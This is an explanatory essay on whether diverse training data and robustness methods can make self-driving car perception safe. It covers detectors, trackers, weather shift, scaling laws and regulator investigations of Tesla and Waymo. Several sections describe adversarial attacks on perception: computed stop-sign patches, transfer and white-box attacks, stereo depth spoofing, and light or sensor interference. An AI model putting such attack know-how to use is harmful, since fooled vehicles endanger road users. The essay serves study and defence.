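# Whether diverse training data and robustness methods can make self-driving perception safe enough for public roads

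## How a self-driving car perceives the road, and the argument for training it on more

A self-driving car uses software, rather than a human driver, to steer, accelerate and brake. Its perception system turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of the objects, signs, lanes and distances around the car. Engineers train models, mostly deep neural networks, to recognise things such as cyclists and stop signs from very large collections of examples, rather than writing rules for each. They then rely on those models on streets that were not in the examples.

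Self-driving cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports a total of more than 200 million miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Over the same years, researchers have shown that learned perception can fail, sometimes badly, in conditions missing from its training data and when someone arranges objects or light to deceive it. A common argument is that these cars should stay out of traffic until more varied training data and more robust models have fixed both problems. How far that argument holds depends on how the perception system works, and the example of a single stop sign illustrates most of the relevant details.

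### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, and its camera takes 20 images a second. A neural network called a detector processes each image separately and returns a set of boxes, each with a label (such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian") and a confidence score. The system drops boxes that score below a threshold.

How early a detector finds a sign depends largely on the sign's size in the image. For a simple camera, that size is $s = fL/D$, where $L$ is the real width of the sign, $D$ its distance and $f$ the focal length of the lens. At 40 metres the sign is half as wide as at 20 and covers a quarter as many pixels. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed a real roadside sign with a phone along a car's line of travel and ran several standard detectors on the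 video. YOLO v3, a fast detector common in research, found the sign in every frame within 20 metres, in 80 percent of frames between 20 and 25 metres, and in none beyond 40. The older YOLO v2 found it in only 31 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. Faster R-CNN, a slower design, found it in every frame within 45 metres.

A single detection is not enough to make the car brake. A tracker links detections in successive images into a single object and predicts where that object should appear next. It adds an object to its list only after several detections in a row, and deletes it only after several misses in a row. Wang and colleagues report that Apollo, the driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu, requires four detections to add an object and six misses to delete it. Another setting, from the research literature, requires four and forty. At 30 miles per hour and 20 images a second,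 the car moves about 0.67 metres between images. Under the Apollo setting, the tracker therefore adds a sign after the car has detected it continuously for two to three metres, and deletes it after about four metres of continuous misses. Intermittent misses do little harm, but a detector that fails continuously for half a second can cause the tracker to lose the sign.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested sign recognition in four commercial car models and found that systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, however long that takes.

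Fusion then combines the camera's output with data from the other sensors and the map. A camera records light and colour, so it can capture lettering and traffic signals, but software has to infer distance from the picture. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the three-dimensional shape of the scene, by day or night. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it works through rain, fog and dust that would block a camera's view. Waymo (2026) describes lidar and radar as the backup when dirt or weather limits what a camera can see. The map holds lanes and signs recorded on earlier drives. Waymo treats it as one more input, which frees the onboard computer to process whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

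This redundancy is weaker for stop signs than for pedestrians. Lidar can detect an upright plate at the roadside, but only the camera or the map can show that it bears the word STOP. If the sign is too new to be on the map, the car has to rely on the camera alone to identify it.

In the last step, the planner takes the list, sets a stopping point at the line and chooses a path and speed, which a controller turns into braking. Wang and colleagues put the braking distance from 30 miles per hour at around 15 metres, which requires a hard deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, which they count as safe, the same car needs about 26 metres. With YOLO v3 as its only source, the tracker would list the sign 17 or 18 metres away at the latest, so the car could stop by braking hard, with a fifth of a second to spare. A driverless taxi has better cameras than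 a phone and usually has the sign on its map, but the calculation shows why engineers care far more about detection at some distances than at others.

Real systems do not always keep these stages apart. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* recounts how Tesla scrapped its older code for an end-to-end design, in which one network goes from camera images towards driving commands. It argues that Tesla's system differs less from Waymo's than fans of either company suppose. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar signals before producing the list of objects. Waymo keeps an explicit list partly so that a separate onboard layer can check each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. That layer would probably not catch a stop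 sign that was missing from both the list and the map.

The consequences of a perception error also depend on how automated the car is. SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road and step in when needed. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and times of day it was designed for), and no one stands ready to correct it. Most published experiments on attacks use bare detectors or driver assistance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran some of their tests on OpenPilot, a Level 2 system that works from camera images. Their results should be applied cautiously to a Level 4 car with lidar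 and a map. Waymo says that good driver assistance does not translate into full autonomy either. It calls the step up from a better Level 2 system a "false summit", because human supervisors deal with situations that the software then never has to handle. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, though the reasoning seems sound.

### What a detector learns from its examples

A detector's training set consists of images in which people, or increasingly other models, have drawn a box round each object and named it. Each image $x$ is paired with its correct boxes and labels $y$. The network $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, often many millions of numbers. For each training image, the network predicts boxes and labels, a loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong they are, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the average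 loss is small. Engineers then check the network on labelled images held back from training.

What they estimate in this way is the average-case error, an expectation over conditions:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big]$$

The expected error is the mean error over scenes drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$, the mix of places, weather, objects and cameras from which the examples came. A low error on held-back images is good evidence of a low error on further images from $\mathcal{D}$, but little evidence of a low error on any other mix. Many different settings of $\theta$ fit the training images about equally well. Some rely on the lettering of a stop sign, others on its red colour or the pole underneath, and the difference shows only when a sign lacks one of those cues.

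An average accuracy score can also hide failures in conditions that appear in the training data. If one training image in ten thousand shows a sign under snow, a detector that misses every such sign loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. That loss is too small to notice in the overall score, but a driver in Michigan's Upper Peninsula in January would notice the missed signs within a day.

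Commercial systems have this weakness too. In a dissertation proposal, von Stein describes driving networks as brittle under common shifts in their input, and reports that small perturbations can make the networks in road-tested commercial driver-assistance systems violate properties that safety depends on.

### Snow on the sign, or a sticker

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used, arising without anyone trying to cause an error. In a physical attack, someone without access to the car's software changes the scene, or what a sensor receives, to cause a perception error. Either can keep a car from detecting a stop sign, and the two may look much alike in a single image.

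Wet snow stuck to the left half of a stop sign can hide the S and most of the T, make the outline ragged and turn part of the red white. Nobody chose this pattern, which is a random effect of the weather. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) stresses how widely snow conditions vary, from a light dusting to a complete whiteout, along with ice, slush and roadside snowbanks. By then the company had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, compared with more than 100 million fully autonomous miles overall. In the formula, snow replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with another distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, but the result is still an average. A developer can therefore estimate how often the system misses snowy signs by testing it on collected or simulated examples, and can usually reduce the misses by adding such examples to the training set. Waymo did this kind of work even for snow in New Orleans,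 which it describes as a once-in-a-century event.

Now take a clean sign with an adversarial patch on it, a printed pattern that someone has computed to make a model misread the object underneath. The patch may cover less of the sign than the snow did, and any human driver still reads STOP. The pattern, however, is the result of a search for whatever the detector handles worst. The relevant quantity is then the worst-case error, which has a maximum inside the average:

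$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

For each scene, the calculation finds the most harmful change $\delta$ in a permitted set $\Delta$, then averages the harm over scenes. The set $\Delta$ defines what the attacker can do. In Chen and colleagues' version, it contains all pixel changes up to a fixed size $\epsilon$. For a sticker, it would contain every printable change to a limited part of the sign, as a camera would record it from various distances.

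The two numbers can lie very far apart. Suppose that of a thousand ways to deface a sign exactly one makes the detector miss it. Vandals who pick at random cause a miss one time in a thousand. An attacker who can find the right one causes a miss every time, and the detector's average error has not changed at all. Chen and colleagues measured something similar when they altered the pixels of the car ahead in recorded driving video and compared OpenPilot's distance estimates before and after. For cars within 20 metres, random noise moved the estimate by 0.30 metres on average, and the strongest computed change by 34.45 metres. (These were digital edits, and the random and computed changes need not have been equal in size.)

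In their stop sign test, by contrast, random noise cut the detector's mAP50 to about 70 percent, while the same strong algorithm left it at 95 percent. The score mAP50 measures detection accuracy from 0 to 100 percent and counts a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half. The result shows that an attack algorithm can miss changes to an image that would do more damage. Any worst-case error that researchers measure by attacking a model is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum, and a model that survives one attack may fail under another.

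How well an attacker can search depends on what the attacker knows. Gao's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, makes the usual distinction between white-box and black-box attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's internals and can calculate which changes raise its error fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker has to probe the model from outside, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. An attack that works on a model other than the one it was built on is said to transfer. Transfer is the realistic route for attacking cars on sale because, as Wang and colleagues point out in their study of commercial systems, makers keep the models closed and nobody has a general way to reconstruct them.

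A pattern designed to fool one detector may not transfer even to another copy of the same detector. For their 2023 study, Wang and colleagues obtained a stop sign pattern from the researchers who had designed it to fool Faster R-CNN, and tested it on another copy of Faster R-CNN. That copy detected the sign in every frame up to 40 metres, and missed it in about 47 percent of frames between 40 and 45 metres. They suspect that the two copies had different trained parameters.

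Distance also limits patches. *AdROD*, a 2026 paper on a more robust detector, reports a trial of a patch on a real stop sign on a private road. Against an undefended detector, the patch was ineffective from 20 to 12 metres, where the camera could not resolve the pattern, but its success rate was 0.78 between 12 and 8 metres and 1.00 between 8 and 4. A car doing 30 miles per hour should already be braking by the time it is 12 metres from the sign.

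A physical attack, such as a sticker on a sign, differs from distribution shift, such as snow on a sign, in that someone intends to fool the car. Graffiti on a sign is distribution shift if the person who painted it wasn't thinking about cars. Packing snow onto a sign to fool a taxi is a physical attack, although the result may be no worse than that of bad weather. Gao uses the terms more loosely and counts randomly placed stickers as physical attacks.

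The same error can also arise either from an attack or by chance. Stereo cameras estimate depth by matching points between two images taken side by side, and a repeating pattern has several plausible matches. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can use such patterns to control how far away an obstacle appears. A striped fence can cause the same kind of error by chance. "These things can also happen naturally," says Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

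### The argument and its four premises

Training diversity is the range of places, weather, objects and situations in the training data, which can be recorded, altered or simulated. Robustness methods aim to improve how a model performs in the worst case. Adversarial training, for example, adds inputs deliberately altered to make the model fail. Some people argue that self-driving cars should stay off public roads until diverse data and robustness methods have made their perception safe enough.

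1. Perception fails on inputs unlike its training data.
2. Such inputs occur on public roads, by accident or design.
3. Training diversity and robustness methods remove enough of these failures.
4. Developers can demonstrate the removal before deployment.

Therefore, operation in traffic should wait for that demonstration.

Few people dispute that perception fails on unfamiliar inputs, and nobody doubts that snow and graffiti occur. Experiments on private roads cannot establish how often anyone attacks a car on a public road. The argument depends more on the claims that training can remove enough failures and that someone can demonstrate it has. If either claim is false, a call to delay self-driving cars until that demonstration amounts to a call to ban them.

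The meaning of "enough" also depends on which of the two formulas one uses. A developer can estimate an average over snowy roads by sampling them. A maximum over everything an attacker might print is harder to establish, because failed attacks give only a lower bound and proofs are difficult to obtain. Someone who accepts the argument for weather may therefore reasonably doubt it for stickers.

Rampazzi's work raises a different doubt, about whether training is the right way to fix every failure. The stereo weakness appears in learned models, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues also found it in two conventional matching algorithms, which have no training data to diversify. They trace it to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. Their defence changes how the software handles repeated patterns. Rampazzi told the University of Florida that the aim is to fix the root cause "instead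 of just adding more data on it".

Calls for stronger protection before deployment go back almost a decade. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers Are the Real Obstacle for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2017) argued that makers would have to defend against adversarial machine learning before autonomous trucks and taxis took to the road. In 2021 a team at the University of California, Irvine, told 31 companies about a weakness it had found in driving systems, and 19 replied that they were investigating. Wang, one of the researchers, told Murray, who wrote about the work for the university, that feedback on it would help make the technology safer "before wide deployment". Chen and colleagues see an urgent need for robust and scalable defences, and Gao wants more rigorous safety standards. None of them goes quite as far as the conclusion above. Wang refers only to "wide" deployment, which leaves room for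 a limited service, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Gao asks operators to take existing cars off the road.

Driverless taxis are already in service, so "before deployment" now mostly means before they expand to another city, faster roads, or their first winter. The usual argument against delaying an expansion is that delay would also lead to deaths if driverless cars already cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers do, as Waymo reports of its own fleet.

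## What more diverse training data can and cannot fix

If a detector misses snowy stop signs because its training set contains hardly any, the obvious remedy is to add some. Developers can record more driving, search existing recordings for rare scenes, alter ordinary images, or create new scenes with a simulator or a generative model. These methods differ considerably in cost and in what they leave out.

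### Where the extra examples come from

The most direct way to diversify training data is to send cars with a full set of sensors to new cities in different seasons, then have people or models label the recordings. Real recordings include effects that nobody thought to ask for, such as the spray behind a lorry or road salt drying on a lens, but they are slow to collect. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of unusual driving situations that took two years to record. Its makers selected recordings with bad weather, road closures and accidents. Even so, 88 percent of the scenarios take place in daylight, and the makers count night driving as a rare condition. Night driving is common, so this presumably reflects when the recording cars went out.

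A company with a large fleet has the opposite problem, since it records far more than anyone can label. Mining means searching those recordings for the scenes worth labelling. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) shows one way to do it. Software first lists the elements in each scene, and then gives each element $e$ a rarity score:

$$r(e) = \log \frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of scenes, $n_e$ is the number that contain the element, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite. Among 200,000 scenes, an element that appears in half of them scores about 0.7, and one that appears in only 20 scores about 9.2. The software combines these element scores into a scene score, adjusted for length so that a busy but ordinary street does not rank as rare because it contains many things. The researchers kept the top 1.25 percent of about 200,000 scenes, or about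 2,500 images, and human reviewers cut those to the 1,000 hardest. They used these for testing and most of the rest for training, but a developer can use the same procedure to choose training examples.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that adding rare scenarios helped a driving model more than adding scenarios at random. Mining therefore seems worthwhile. Its main weakness is that software can only rank what it has recognised. If the detector missed a cyclist in fog, the cyclist is not on the list of elements and the software ranks the scene as an empty road. Another drawback is that the length adjustment ranks a mattress in heavy traffic below the same mattress on a quiet street.

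Altering images is much cheaper. To add fog, software usually mixes the colour of each pixel with the colour of the fog, in a proportion that depends on distance:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

$J$ is the pixel's colour in the clear image, $d$ the distance to whatever it shows, $A$ the colour of the fog and $\beta$ its density. The boxes drawn on the clear image remain correct, so the foggy copy needs no new labels. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) extends this equation and applies it to Waymo's public research images at four densities from 0.03 to 0.12. If $\beta$ is per metre, as is usual, about 30 percent of the light from a sign 40 metres away gets through the thinnest of these fogs, and less than 1 percent through the thickest.

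The standard equation assumes that fog is uniform and leaves out its other effects, such as wet roads, haloes around headlights and drivers slowing down. Even the "light" setting, a density of 0.03, limits visibility to roughly 100 metres, which is thick by the standard of meteorologists, who define fog as visibility below a kilometre. Snow is harder to simulate. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) includes an augmentation that uses a standard software library to draw snowflakes over a clear image. This makes the image noisier but does not reproduce snow covering lane markings or half of a stop sign.

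In a simulator, engineers build the scene as they would for a video game and render what each camera and lidar would receive. They can put a child behind a parked van at dusk, move the van half a metre, and render the scene again. The labels are exact because the software placed every object. However, rendered surfaces differ from real ones in ways a network can detect, so a detector may do well in the simulator but worse in the real world. The simulator also contains only the hazards someone thought to model.

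The newest option is learned world models, which are trained on recorded driving and generate new video of a street with chosen objects in chosen places. *M4World* (2026) describes one that generates minute-long videos in six camera views at once. Its makers tested it on trucks hauling trees, which their detector had trouble with. They adapted the world model with a few real clips of such trucks, generated more clips, and trained the detector on them. The detector then found substantially more of the trucks and did about as well as before on ordinary traffic.

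WMGen-v1, the system in *One Image is All You Need* (2026), expands a single picture into written descriptions of plausible scenes, which an image generator then draws. Detectors trained only on its images remained competitive with detectors trained on real ones. The paper warns that conventional generators tend to get spatial and physical relations wrong in complex scenes, and a detector trained on such images will learn those mistakes. Both systems also depend on someone noticing the problem first. In the case of *M4World*, tree trucks were already known to cause trouble, and footage of some was available. Its method usefully turns a few examples of a known hazard into many, but it does little about hazards that nobody has met yet.

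### Measured gains in bad weather

Researchers can't easily establish how much all this helps, partly because the test sets are small. Foggy Driving, a collection of real images for testing detectors in fog, contains 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). If each image held one object and a detector missed a tenth of them, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the improvements researchers hope to detect.

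*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* tested which training data help in bad conditions, using ACDC, a dataset of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. It trained models on clear images plus images from one bad condition, then tested them on every condition. The best training data for a condition was generally its own, except that training on snow or rain improved performance in fog more than training on fog did. Among synthetic images, night and rain helped most overall, and combining the conditions did not give the best result. So a developer cannot assume that adding more kinds of synthetic images is always better, and has to test each mixture.

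Their scores are hard to compare across conditions. The model trained on clear and night images scored 24.5 on night scenes, 32.0 on clear scenes and 46.2 on fog. Fog cannot make objects easier to detect, so the groups of images must differ in other ways, perhaps in how many distant or half-hidden objects they contain.

*Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) addresses the cost of labelling by having SAM3, a large general-purpose vision model, label the images. The researchers recorded 25 driving scenarios on various routes in different weather and light, then retrained YOLOv8, a small fast detector, on SAM3's labels. They report that mAP, the usual accuracy score, rose by 28.65 percent in highway fog, by 32.73 percent in direct sunlight on a residential street, and by 16.04 percent across all scenarios, to an average of 50.23 percent. If these gains are percentage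 points, the detector's average started at about 34 percent, and if they are relative, it started at about 43 percent. Either way, the improvement is large for a method that needs no human labelling. However, the final score is still low, and the small detector can learn only from objects that SAM3 found. The researchers conclude that cameras face physical limits in such conditions and that safe operation will need other sensors as well.

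Training can also use bad-weather images that have no labels. DA Faster R-CNN, an older method that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reviews, trains a detector on labelled clear images while pushing its internal representation of foggy images to resemble that of clear ones, so that it can apply what it learned in clear weather to fog. Like most methods of this kind, it requires retraining the detector, and researchers usually report the result as an average accuracy score.

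A score such as mAP is a poor guide to whether a car will stop, because it summarises performance over all confidence thresholds, whereas a car runs at one. If the threshold is 0.5 and fog lowers a detector's confidence in a stop sign from 0.8 to 0.45, the system discards the detection. Yet mAP may hardly change if fog lowers the confidence of false detections just as much, because the ranking of true and false detections stays the same. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* examines whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover the missed objects, while setting a statistical bound on the fraction missed and reporting the increase in false alarms. This would need no new training images, but the developer would still need enough labelled examples of each kind of weather to set the thresholds.

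### How error falls as driving data grows

Larger training sets tend to improve learned models in a regular way. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the usual form, in which the loss on held-back data follows a power of the amount of training data $x$:

$$L_{\text{val}} \propto x^{c}$$

The exponent $c$ is negative and depends on the task. If it were −0.2, halving the loss would take 32 times as much data, and halving it again would take another 32-fold increase. A developer who knows the exponent can estimate how much driving to record to reach a target loss, which is one reason for studying these curves.

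Several groups have looked for such curves in driving, and *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) collects their results. Baniodeh and colleagues found power-law improvements for a model that both forecasts how other road users will move and plans the car's path. Zheng and colleagues found the same for models that imitate human driving. In a study of end-to-end driving by Naumann and colleagues, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling added about the same improvement. This held in open-loop tests, which compare the model's plan with what a human driver did, and in closed-loop tests, where the model drives in a simulator and its decisions affect what happens next.

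All of these studies measure forecasting, planning or driving as a whole. Better perception may account for part of the gains in an end-to-end model, but the curves do not show how much, or how often a car will miss a pedestrian at night. Research on generated data has a similar limitation. *OpenLongTail* (2026) adds synthetic footage of rare situations to a driving model's training data and scores the model by how well it drives in simulation, with categories for cyclists, work zones and uncommon vehicles. Two of the training mixtures it compares had the same overall collision rate, 5.6 percent, although their driving scores differed slightly. A simulated collision may result from missing an object or from recognising it and then making a bad decision.

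The curves also describe the average loss over conditions much like those in the training data. For places missing from that data, variety probably matters more than volume. *DriveVLA-W0* cites a large robotics study by Lin and colleagues in which robots performed better in unfamiliar settings as the number of different training environments and objects grew, again roughly following a power law. Controlling a robot arm is very different from driving, but a driving model would probably learn more from a tenth city than from another million miles in the first.

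### A thousand rare hazards

A smooth curve for the average can coexist with a long list of things that the model has never seen. A made-up example shows how long. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, and a car meets each kind on average once in 20 million miles. If encounters with a given kind occur independently of one another and at a constant rate, the chance of not having met it after $m$ miles is

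$$P(\text{unseen}) = e^{-m/20{,}000{,}000}$$

After 10 million recorded miles, the chance that any given kind is missing from the data is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61 percent, so on average about 607 of the 1,000 kinds are missing. After 20 million miles, about 368 are still missing. If the kinds are also independent of each other, the actual number missing after 10 million miles will usually be within about 30 of 607.

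When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025, it noted that the company's cars were covering about two million miles a week. By these figures, a fleet of that size, trained on the first 10 million miles and then not updated, would meet a hazard of a kind missing from its training data about 61 times a week. Training on 20 million miles would reduce this to about 37 times a week. Not all of these encounters would cause harm. A detector may recognise a new kind of truck well enough from its resemblance to other trucks, and lidar registers a solid object even if the software can't classify it.

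The assumption of equal rates is far too optimistic. Under the assumptions above, it would take about 138 million miles to reduce the expected number of missing kinds of hazard to one, and Waymo has already driven more than that. Suppose instead that half the hazards occur once in 2 million miles and the other half once in 200 million.

| Miles recorded | Kinds never seen, equal rates | Kinds never seen, mixed rates |
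|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 607 | 479 |
| 20 million | 368 | 452 |
| 100 million | 7 | 303 |
| 200 million | fewer than 1 | 184 |

When hazards occur at different rates, the first few million miles cover the more common ones, and progress after that is slow. Doubling from 10 to 20 million miles removes only 27 kinds of hazard from the list. Real hazards almost certainly vary in frequency by much more than a factor of a hundred.

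Independence fails too. Snow hazards arrive together in storms, and 10 million miles in Phoenix would probably record none of them. A fleet that drives the same streets every day learns less from each new mile than the formula supposes. Besides, one example is rarely enough to learn from. With equal rates and 200 million miles, each kind would turn up 10 times on average, but about 458 of the 1,000 kinds would still have fewer than 10 examples. Targeted recording, mining and generated scenes all try to do better than waiting for chance encounters, and for hazards that someone can name in advance they often will. (How many miles it takes to prove a car safe is a separate question, which belongs with testing.)

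### Failures that regulators have investigated

Missing training data is probably not the main cause of self-driving failures on the road. A few investigations and recalls involved cars that failed to recognise unusual things, but in several others the car recognised the situation and then did the wrong thing.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone, is the clearest case of failed perception. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

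NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage of a defect investigation. The probe now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In its opening document for the new stage, NHTSA (2026) added six more incidents that may be related. The investigation still appears to be open. In July, the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, including how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla previously used radar as well as cameras, but began moving to cameras alone in 2021.

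More diverse data would probably have solved only part of this. The July letter describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common, and a company with millions of cars on the road probably has plenty of footage of low sun. When glare saturates a camera, the image no longer shows the car ahead, and training cannot recover it from that image. Training can teach a system to recognise when it is blinded, so that it slows down or warns the driver in time. Tesla began working on an update of this kind in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced "direct photon counting", a way of reading its cameras that it says eliminates the degradation from glare. In March, NHTSA did not yet know which cars had it.

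Waymo's trouble with school buses seems to have been mostly a prediction failure rather than a perception failure. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. According to the company's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that August had changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The new software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way. More pictures of school buses would not have corrected this error. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and reported no collisions.

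The violations continued after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one in Austin, Texas, on a clear January morning. The Waymo car stopped and queried a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The query suggests that the car's perception system was uncertain about the signals. More training examples might reduce that uncertainty, but the car had already stopped, and the decisive error was the assistant's wrong answer.

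In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Reuters report in Claims Journal, 2026). Schools have recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo responded that it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The cause of the later incidents is an open question until NHTSA finishes its inquiry.

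A May 2026 recall involved an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch it could not safely cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and drove in. As an interim remedy, Waymo shrank the operational design domain by no longer sending cars to faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This change took effect the same day, long before anyone could have collected new data and retrained a model.

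Waymo's errors at freeway closures come closest to the failures that proponents of diverse training data would expect. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The remedy changed both how the cars recognise construction zones and how they prioritise hazards, and every driverless car had it by 29 June.

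That did not prevent at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, reported by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, and three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days after another update. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and within days the company issued two more recalls, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*. One recall concerned closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Together they covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

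Traffic cones are common, and Waymo had logged more than 100 million miles of driving before these incidents. Cone arrangements may vary so much that the cars still had too few examples of the relevant kinds, or the cars may have detected the cones well enough but misinterpreted them. The published reports do not distinguish between these explanations. They are also a skewed sample of perception errors, because regulators hear about failures that end in a crash, a citation or a video online. If a car misses a sign at an empty junction, probably nobody outside the company will know.

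### Why variety offers little protection against a computed pattern

None of these cases involved an attacker. The methods above produce examples of what happens on roads or what somebody imagines might happen, and those examples are very unlikely to include a computed pattern such as an adversarial patch.

A sticker made of a 10-by-10 grid of squares, each in one of eight colours, can have $8^{100}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. If one in $10^{20}$ of these made a certain detector miss a stop sign, about $2 \times 10^{70}$ patterns would work. If a fleet recorded a billion signs with random stickers, the chance that even one sticker was harmful would be about one in 100 billion. An attacker, however, searches for a harmful pattern instead of relying on chance. These numbers are illustrative, and real graffiti is far from random, but no realistic amount of recording would change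 the conclusion.

Nor would one lucky recording help much, since one image out of a billion contributes almost nothing to the average loss.

Diverse data may still give some protection as a side effect. A detector trained on thousands of signs half hidden by snow, branches and stickers may learn to use outline, colour and lettering together, so a patch has to disrupt more of them. Retraining also changes the detector's parameters, and a difference in parameters probably spoiled the stop sign pattern that Wang and colleagues borrowed. But an attacker who can study the new model can run the search again, and random variety in the training data does not guarantee that the search will fail. To train against computed patterns, developers have to run the search themselves, as they do in adversarial training.

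## Physical attacks on cameras, lidar and depth estimation

Stickers on signs are the best-known physical attacks, but an attacker can also shine light at a camera, scratch its lens or interfere with its electronics. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception published between 2019 and 2025. In 41 of them, the attack altered a sensor's input. The most useful way to group such attacks is by where they act, because that largely determines what the attacker has to reach and whether anyone nearby could notice.

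| Where the attack acts | Cause of the error | Access needed | What a person nearby would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object's surface | The software misreads a pattern or shape | The object itself, or a place beside the road | The pattern, which may pass for graffiti or decoration |
| Light or heat reaching the sensor | Extra radiation changes the recording | A clear line of sight to the car | A bright lamp, or nothing if the radiation is infrared |
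| The sensor itself | A mark on the lens distorts the image | A short time alone with the car | Ordinary wear |
| The sensor's electronics | Interference changes the signal inside the camera | A transmitter close enough to the car | Nothing unusual in the street |

Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks, which don't require knowing how the target system works, mostly target cameras, while published attacks on lidar and radar usually assume that the attacker has that knowledge.

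### Patterns on signs and clothes

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and caused a neural network to classify it as a speed limit sign. The network misclassified the sign in every image taken from a set of fixed positions and in about 85 percent of the video frames sampled from a moving car. This was a white-box attack, and the network only had to classify a sign that the researchers had already cropped out of the picture, without controlling a car. Still, the study showed that a computed pattern could remain effective when printed and viewed from different angles and from a passing car, which many people had doubted.

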